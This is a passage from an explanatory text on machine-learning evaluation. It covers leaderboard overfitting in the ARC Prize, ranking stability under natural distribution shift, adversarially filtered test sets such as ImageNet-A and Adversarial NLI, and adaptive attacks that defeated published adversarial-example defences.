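ARC Prize tests whether AI systems can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply that rule to a new grid and produce the exact result.

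The first version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, had 100 private tasks. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that all four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 tasks to compute the scores that entrants saw during the contest. They estimate that entrants had received about 10,000 scores and call this a significant risk of overfitting, because each score can reveal a little about the hidden tasks. Their estimate may be low, since entrants made 17,789 submissions in 2024 alone, although some of these may not have produced a score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites ARC Prize as a case of a slow information leak.

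The 100 tasks also determined the final ranking, so there was no separate private leaderboard to expose overfitting. ARC was otherwise better protected than a yes-or-no contest, because an answer can be a grid of up to 900 cells in ten colours and must match exactly. Random answers score zero, so the boosting attack has nothing to combine. Entrants could still use the scores to choose between methods that happened to solve different tasks.

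#### Two winners on other hidden tasks

In 2024, the organisers added another 100 hidden tasks, which they call semi-private because the tasks are sent to companies' models over the internet. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives two earlier winners' scores on these tasks. Comparing these scores with the winners' original ones provides a rough test for overfitting.

| Winner | Original private tasks | Semi-private tasks | Difference, with 95% margin |
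|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber (2020) | 20% | 17% | −3 ± 11 points |
| The ARChitects (2024) | 53.5% | 56% | +2.5 ± 14 points |

Neither result suggests severe overfitting. The ARChitects did slightly better on the new tasks, even though the old ones had already been used to produce thousands of scores. But with 100 tasks in each set, an inflation of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, since the organisers were unsure whether their sets matched.

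A second leaderboard allowed commercial models and much more computing power. The organisers treated a result on it as overfitted if its scores on the semi-private tasks and on 400 public ones differed by more than 10 points. One entry scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 15.3 points, or about 2.8 standard errors.

Part of that gap probably exists because the public tasks are easier. Four commercial models that the organisers tested with one standard prompt also scored 3 to 7 points higher on the public tasks. The 10-point rule is somewhat strict for sets of this size, because a system that solves about half of the tasks would show a gap that large by chance about 7% of the time, even if the sets were equally hard.

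#### The redesign

For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the organisers made two separate hidden sets of 120 tasks each. Entrants get feedback on the semi-private set during the contest, and the private set determines the final ranking. According to the 2024 report, this arrangement eliminates the risk of overfitting to the private set. That is true of feedback during a single contest, but if the organisers reuse the private tasks every year, the final results will still reveal a little about them, though far less than thousands of leaderboard scores would.

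The organisers also tried to make the sets equally hard. They had more than 400 people attempt candidate tasks, then assigned tasks to sets so that the average human success rate differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each final task, so the difficulty of any one task is uncertain. Tasks that are equally hard for people may also not be equally hard for AI systems. A gap between a system's semi-private and private scores could therefore have causes other than overfitting.

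*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. On the private set, the top three teams scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, and the next two scored 6.67% and 6.53%. The thousands of leaderboard scores came from other tasks, so they could not have inflated these figures directly. But the private set is small. If the top two systems' errors were independent, the winner's 7.5-point lead would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The gap between fourth and fifth place was less than a fifth of one task.

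## Test sets that shift or are chosen by an adversary

TrojAI's detectors did much worse on models from other rounds, although nobody had selected those models to defeat them. Deliberate selection can make a test harder still. New test data can depart from the original distribution in three ways, in order of severity:

1. In a natural shift, the data come from another time, place or source, and nobody consults a model when choosing them.
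2. In a filtered test, the host keeps the items that a chosen model gets wrong.
3. A responsive opponent studies the finished entry and then builds inputs to defeat it.

### Natural shift

Models' scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 might fall on a line only because ImageNetV2's makers copied the original so closely. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) looked at larger changes in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They scored 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Seven were natural shifts, made up of unmodified photographs or video frames. In many others, a program had altered the images, for example by blurring them.

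After the accuracy scale was stretched near 0% and 100%, a line fitted to the 78 models without any special robustness method explained almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00). It explained 95% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 95% and 83% on two sets of video frames. The second video set was small, and its categories did not match ImageNet's well.

A model can lose less accuracy than another on new data and still be the worse choice. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%, the second loses more but is still more accurate on the new data. Taori and colleagues therefore measure robustness as how far a model's accuracy on the new data is above the line that predicts it from accuracy on the original test. This gives no credit for accuracy on the original test itself. By this measure, most methods meant to improve robustness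 did little on images from a new source. Training on far more data sometimes helped, but not much. One model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6.

Tests on altered images were a poor substitute for tests on new images. A model's height above the line on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with its height above the line on ImageNetV2. For adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05.

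*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to over 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks. The table shows some of the results, again on a stretched accuracy scale.

| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
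| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other cameras, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, models stayed on the line relating old scores to new ones when their settings, training time or amount of training data changed. A developer who improved the old score could therefore expect a better new score, much as on SQuAD's new sources.

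Two shifted test sets can seem to confirm each other because scores on both depend on the score on the original test set. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the effect of performance on the original set before comparing language models' scores on different shifted sets.

#### Where the old score fails

The linear trend did not hold on Camelyon17, where models have to recognise tumours in tissue samples. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on samples from a new one. The task has two classes, so the worst models did no better than guessing. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

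One possible reason is that samples from the same hospital resemble each other, so the test set contains fewer independent cases than samples. The brain-decoding contest on Kaggle had the same problem because its recordings came from seven people. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with near-copies of a few pictures, and the new scores became much less predictable.

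Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the link, with an R² of 0.44. The R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures. So we can't predict whether the ranking will hold under a shift from a simple description such as "add noise".

The relationship can even reverse, so that models that do better on the old data do worse on the new. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause this.

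The ranking of two detectors can reverse when the dataset changes, which would matter to a contest host. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compares detectors meant to recognise images from outside a model's usual classes. It measures the share of these unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. One detector, NegLabel, compares each image with a list of extra words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. NegLabel beat a simpler detector by 13.1 points when the familiar images came from ImageNet, but trailed it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 38.4 on MNIST. It had selected nearly the same words each time, and they suited only the ImageNet task.

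The leading entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a Kaggle contest on face-swapped videos, also did worse on the private test. That test included real-world deepfakes as well as the organisers' own (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*).

#### Why the shift has to be independent of the models

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the line, which also shows how an adversary can break it. Each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs from one class are normally distributed around a centre μ, and inputs from the other around −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, which we can scale to length 1, and answers according to the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

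Φ(θ·μ/σ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Now suppose μ moves a distance β in some direction Δ. The new accuracy is

Φ((θ·μ + β θ·Δ)/σ).

The product θ·Δ is 1 if the shift and the weights point in the same direction, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the shift's direction is random and independent of the model, the product is typically about 1/√d, which is close to zero when d is large. Every model then keeps nearly the same accuracy. In the full version, the distance between the classes and the amount of noise can also change. This changes the slope of the line, but the models still fall close to it.

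An adversary who knows a model's weights θ can choose Δ = −θ. Suppose models A and B each have 95% accuracy and 10,000 input numbers, and the shift is β = 2σ. A random shift typically changes either model's accuracy by about 0.2 points. A shift aimed at A cuts A's accuracy to 36%, but B still scores 85% under that shift if the dot product of the two models' weights is 0.3. The models' original scores were equal and the shifts were the same size, so the difference is due only to the adversary's knowledge of A.

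### Tests filtered against a model

Filtering uses this kind of knowledge, although the host usually wants hard questions and has no wish to hurt a particular entrant. ImageNet-A is a filtered set of photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They built it as follows:

1. They downloaded images tagged with one of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.
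2. They deleted every image that either of two ResNet-50 classifiers got right, or to whose correct class either gave a probability above 15%.
3. They limited how often the same confusion could appear, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx.
4. They picked clear images of a single class by hand.

For dragonflies, the filter reduced 81,413 downloaded images to 8,925. These were narrowed to a shortlist of 1,452, from which 80 were chosen. The finished set has 7,500 images.

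*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) relies on people to find a model's failures. The task is natural language inference, in which a model is given a passage and labels a statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A writer receives a passage and a target label, writes a statement to match, and sees the model's answer. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to a limit. Other people check the statements the model got wrong, and only those that pass go into the test set. The writers worked against BERT, an early language model, in the first of three rounds, and against versions of its stronger successor RoBERTa in the other two.

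#### How filtering can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A gets eight of ten items right and model B gets six.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | All ten items | Items A gets wrong | Items B gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 8/10 | 0/2 | 3/4 |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 6/10 | 1/2 | 0/4 |

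If the host keeps only items 9 and 10, which A gets wrong, A scores zero and B comes first. If the host filters against B instead, A still comes first, but its lead is exaggerated. The model the host filters against scores zero however good it is, so its score doesn't measure its ability.

When a test set consists of images that one model gets wrong, similar models also score poorly on it, even though similarity between models limits overfitting on an ordinary test. Take two ImageNet models with 75% accuracy that are both right or both wrong on 85% of images, the average that Mania and colleagues found. In half of the remaining 15%, the first is wrong and the second is right, so the second scores 7.5/25, or 30%, on the images that the first gets wrong. A near-copy with the same accuracy that agreed with the first model on 98% of images would score only 4%.

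Adversarial NLI contains a reversal in model rankings. The next table compares BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Random guessing on Adversarial NLI would score 33%.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MNLI (matched part) | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 (written against BERT) | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 (written against RoBERTa) | 28.9% | 25.4% |
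| Adversarial NLI, round 3 (written against RoBERTa) | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa leads on both ordinary tests but trails in rounds 2 and 3, which were written against RoBERTa models. With 1,000 test items in round 2, its deficit there could be chance, but its deficit in round 3 is almost four standard errors. The RoBERTa version that the writers faced in round 2, which had extra training, did even worse on that round, at 19.3%.

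#### Unstable rankings and disputed labels

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of filter model matters. They used each of 18 language models to filter four test sets, two on inference and two on common sense. The filtering method, AFLite, trains many weak classifiers on the filter model's internal representation of each item, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats.

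Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. The ranking also changed with the filter. An entrant that came from the same pre-trained model as the filter usually fell several places and never rose.

The rankings were unstable partly because all the models scored within about ten points of each other on the filtered inference tests, and not far above chance, so a few items could change the order. On the common-sense tests, where scores stayed further from chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. But low scores cannot explain why each model did particularly badly when the host filtered the test with a model related to it.

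Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more items on which human annotators had disagreed. Filtering also makes wrong labels more common. Suppose 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no items have a wrong label, and the filter model gives the true answer 90% of the time. It fails on about 98 of the correctly labelled items and appears to fail on 18 of the mislabelled ones, so wrong labels make up 16% of the filtered test instead of 2%. With a filter model that is right 97% of the time, the share is 40%. Checking the surviving items by hand, as the ImageNet-A and Adversarial NLI teams did, therefore matters much more than it would for a random sample.

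#### A source of hard cases

The case for filtering is that an ordinary test contains many items that models can solve by a false shortcut, and removing the easy items shows which weaknesses remain. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models not used in the filtering also did badly on the images in ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, and one of the best models they tested, a transformer with a quite different design, scored 28%. People got about 90% right, so most of the images were not impossible or mislabelled.

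This is good evidence that the models shared real weaknesses, but the scores still depend on the choice of filter. When Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, the points bent sharply at ResNet-50. Weaker models scored close to chance, while above the bend each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On SWAG, a filtered test of common sense, the best model scored 59% when the test was published. Two months later BERT reached 86%, about the same as a human expert. A low score on a filtered test can therefore mean that the items are hard for existing models but not for the next kind of model.

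The individual failures are often more useful than the ranking. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled the development items by hand, by the kind of reasoning each required, to show where each model went wrong. Developers can also train on such failures. When Nie and colleagues added the training data from all three rounds, BERT's score on the combined test rose from 19.8% to 50.5%. Phang and colleagues accept the use of filtered tests to find hard cases, but advise hosts to evaluate a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it.

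### An opponent who sees the defence first

A filtered test stops changing once the host publishes it, but a responsive opponent can keep looking for new failures in each new entry. Adversarial NLI used human writers as this kind of opponent during data collection, and the share of their statements confirmed to have fooled the model fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2. The drop suggests a stronger model, but the rate measures how often these writers succeeded within a few tries. Someone with more time or better knowledge of the model might succeed far more often.

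To score a defence against any permitted opponent, let A be the set of allowed attacks. For an input x with correct answer y, let s(a) be 1 if the defence still gives the right answer after attack a, and 0 if it does not. The worst-case score is

E[min over a in A of s(a)],

where E is the average over inputs. An input counts as a success only if the defence withstands every allowed attack on it. A fixed test set of old attacks instead estimates

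E[average of s(a) over old attacks].

If the old attacks are all allowed, the worst-case score cannot exceed this average, but it can be far lower. Suppose a defence withstands 99.9% of the allowed attacks on every input. It would score about 99.9% on a random sample of those attacks, but its worst-case score is zero because every input has some attack that works. A million samples would estimate the average to within about 0.006 percentage points and leave the worst-case score unknown. An opponent guessing at random would need about 1,000 tries on average to find a successful attack.

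Testing on old attacks gives even less protection than this example implies, because old attacks are not a random sample of the allowed attacks. The distribution they came from doesn't include new kinds of attack, so drawing more samples from it won't produce one.

Sampling would not matter if the host could try every allowed attack, but there are far too many. A small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a common rule lets the attacker change each one by up to 8 steps out of 255. That leaves 17 choices per value and about 10^3,780 possible pictures, so hosts have to search for attacks. A successful attack proves that the worst-case score is lower than they thought, but a failed search may just mean that they searched badly.

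#### Thirteen defences for image classifiers

The history of adversarial examples shows how easily such a search can fail. By 2020, nearly all published defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which the developers had designed for their own defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences. Like the developers, they assumed that the attacker knew the model's weights.

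One of the thirteen was a detector that added random noise to an image and rejected the image if the classifier's class scores changed too much. Its developers had noticed that standard attacks produced images whose scores changed in this way, and they reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and a version of it that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When they also made the altered images stable under noise, it caught none. Because the detector was built to recognise the standard attacks, a fresh sample of those attacks would have confirmed the 71.4%.

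Another defence made a network's output jump after tiny changes to the input. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and the jumps made that direction useless. Combined with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. They conclude that the defence made adversarial training worse. A ranking based on the earlier attacks would have placed adversarial training with the defence above adversarial training alone, even though the combination was weaker.

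Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen does not give an estimate of how often defences fail. But they did not select for weakness, and they report every defence they chose. They also found that no single attack would have defeated all thirteen, and argue that nobody can automate this kind of evaluation. A host therefore cannot replace the responsive opponent with a fixed program that runs the same attacks on every entry.

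According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), stricter testing has since reduced the number of weak defences that attract attention. Adversarial training is one of the few methods that still offers some advantage, though it performs poorly. Researchers have found the same general problem in language models, where defences that stop known attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

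### Which earlier results carry over

After a natural shift, models usually keep their ranking but not their scores. A small adaptivity gap does not limit how far scores can fall, as the results on Amazon reviews showed for SQuAD. The ranking may not hold either, as Camelyon17 showed, so it also needs checking on some data from the new setting.

On a filtered test, the finding of a small adaptivity gap is more likely to hold than the finding that models keep their ranking. If the host randomly splits the filtered items into public and private parts before anyone enters, and there are enough items, the Kaggle evidence gives some reason to expect similar scores on both parts. This is an inference, since the Kaggle study did not examine filtered tests separately. Rankings on ordinary data do not reliably predict rankings on the filtered test, especially for the model used to filter the items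 and models related to it.

Neither result applies to an opponent who chooses a new test distribution for each entry, because the adaptivity gap concerns a single distribution. A detector could score equally well on public and private samples of old attacks and still miss every attack that someone designs for it.
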